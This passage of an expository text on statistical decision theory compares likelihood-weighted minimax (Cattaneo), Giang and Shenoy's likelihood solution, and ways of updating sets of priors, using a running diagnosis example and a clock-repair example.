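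Cattaneo (2013), in *Likelihood decision functions*, also considers raising the relative likelihood to a power α. As α approaches zero, all values of θ count almost equally, and c approaches the minimax value of 0. As α grows, only the most likely value counts, and c approaches the maximum likelihood value of 1.47. Setting α = 1 is natural by analogy with the Bayes strategy, which sums the products of likelihood, loss and prior weight, but it is not required. With α = 2, the likelihood is the same as after two labels of 1, and c is about 0.63.

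The method can also improve on maximum likelihood in estimation. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and an unknown θ, and the loss is the error as a share of θ. The maximum likelihood estimate is x, which is always too low. For an estimate d = s·x, the weighted loss is s − 1 at θ = x, and its largest value for θ above d is 1/(4s), at θ = 2d. These are equal when s is about 1.21. The estimate 1.21x has an expected loss of 0.432 at every θ, compared with 0.5 for maximum likelihood. The best multiple of x is 1.41, with an expected loss of 0.414.

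Cattaneo found that, for estimating a success rate under squared error, the method is the same as minimax for one observation and quickly approaches maximum likelihood as the sample grows, which suits the problem well.

Adding a fixed loss to every action can change the decision, which is a serious drawback. Suppose the doctor also pays a fee for each patient, whatever the guess. If the fee is a tenth of the loss from an error, c rises from 0.41 to about 0.60. If it equals the loss from an error, c is 1.47, as with maximum likelihood. This happens because the likelihood multiplies the fee too, which gives the most likely values of θ more weight. Such a fee does not change minimax, minimax regret or Bayes strategies. Cattaneo replies that statisticians usually treat losses as relative quantities, and mentions regret as a loss that such a fee would not affect. With regret in place of risk,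 c is about 0.54.

### The same rule at different times

When Cattaneo's method is applied to risk, the value of c also depends on when the doctor decides. Before the doctor sees the label, every θ has the same relative likelihood, so the method is ordinary minimax and gives c = 0. After label 1, it gives c = 0.41. If the doctor also waits for the signal x, the likelihood of θ times the probability of a wrong guess is the joint probability of the observations and the state not guessed. The method then becomes the joint rule for the state and the parameter that Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy criticise, and gives c = 0.64.

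So the value of c depends on when the doctor applies the method. Cattaneo acknowledges that evaluations made before and after seeing the data generally disagree. A method can therefore follow the likelihood principle without being dynamically consistent.

Giang and Shenoy's *likelihood solution* also uses the whole likelihood, but compares bets instead of multiplying losses. For example, someone sees a number drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of either −1 or 1. A bet pays $1 if the mean is −1 and nothing if it is 1. If the person would pay 80 cents for the bet when the likelihood of −1 is four times that of 1, then an outcome with a utility of 0.8 corresponds to the pair (1, 0.25), the relative likelihoods of winning and losing.

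One evaluates an action by multiplying the pair for each θ by the relative likelihood of θ, then taking the largest first entry and the largest second entry across all θ. These form the action's pair, and the best action is the one whose pair is most favourable to winning.

In one example, a manufacturer must repair clocks under guarantee. Cleaning a clock costs $0.20 and replacing its works costs $0.50. If the works are damaged, cleaning fails and the total cost is $0.70. A clock has stopped completely with probability 0.7 if it is damaged, but only 0.1 if it just needs cleaning. The minimax strategy is to replace the works every time, whether or not the clock has stopped. The likelihood solution is to replace them only if the clock has stopped. Its expected cost is $0.23 if the clock just needs cleaning, which is 27 cents less than the minimax strategy, and $0.56 if the clock is damaged,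 which is 6 cents more.

The prices of the bets are subjective in this method. In the example, they match the view of someone who considers the two means equally probable in advance, since 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Giang and Shenoy admit that other prices may lead to a different solution. The method thus avoids a prior on θ but needs a similar judgment about the bet. If a guess can only be right or wrong, as in the running example, no prices are needed, and treating the hidden state as part of the unknown leads to the joint rule again.

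### Updating a set of priors

A decision-maker who cannot settle on one prior may be willing to name a set of them. The simplest way to learn from data is then to update every prior in the set and choose the action whose largest expected loss across the updated priors is smallest.

The main objection is that updating may leave a large set of priors unchanged. Suppose the set contains all priors on Θ, and the data are possible at every θ. Any posterior weights then come from some prior, namely those weights divided by the likelihood and rescaled to sum to 1. As Lim and Park note, the updated set is therefore again the set of all priors. In the running example, a doctor who planned to use the minimax regret rule with c = 0.60 would still have the same set after seeing the label. Applying minimax regret again to this set gives c = 0, so the doctor would now want to ignore the label, contrary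 to the plan.

In 1993 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed *maximum likelihood updating*. The decision-maker keeps only the priors that made the data most probable, updates them, and then guards against the worst of them. If the decision-maker starts with all priors on Θ, label 1 is most probable under the prior with all its weight on θ = 0.95. Keeping only that prior gives the maximum likelihood strategy, with c = 1.47.

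The two methods are closer when the set of priors is smaller. Suppose the doctor assumes only that the average of θ under the prior is between 0.4 and 0.6. The probability of label 1 equals this average, so maximum likelihood updating keeps the priors for which this average is 0.6. The worst of them has all its weight on θ = 0.6, which gives c ≈ 0.20. Updating every prior still gives c = 0, because the set includes a prior with all its weight on θ = 0.5.

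The main objection to maximum likelihood updating is that it discards priors that gave the observed data almost as high a probability as the best prior did. When the only observation is label 1, a prior with all its weight on θ = 0.90 gives it a probability of 0.90, and the best prior gives it 0.95. A single label is too little evidence to rule out the first prior and treat the second as certain.

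Cattaneo avoids both extremes by keeping every prior but multiplying its expected loss after the data by the probability it gave to the data, so a loss counts for less under a prior that made the data improbable. This product is the average of likelihood times loss under the prior. When all priors are allowed, the average is largest for a prior that puts all its weight on a single θ. The method therefore gives the same answer as weighting each loss by its likelihood, and c is again 0.41.
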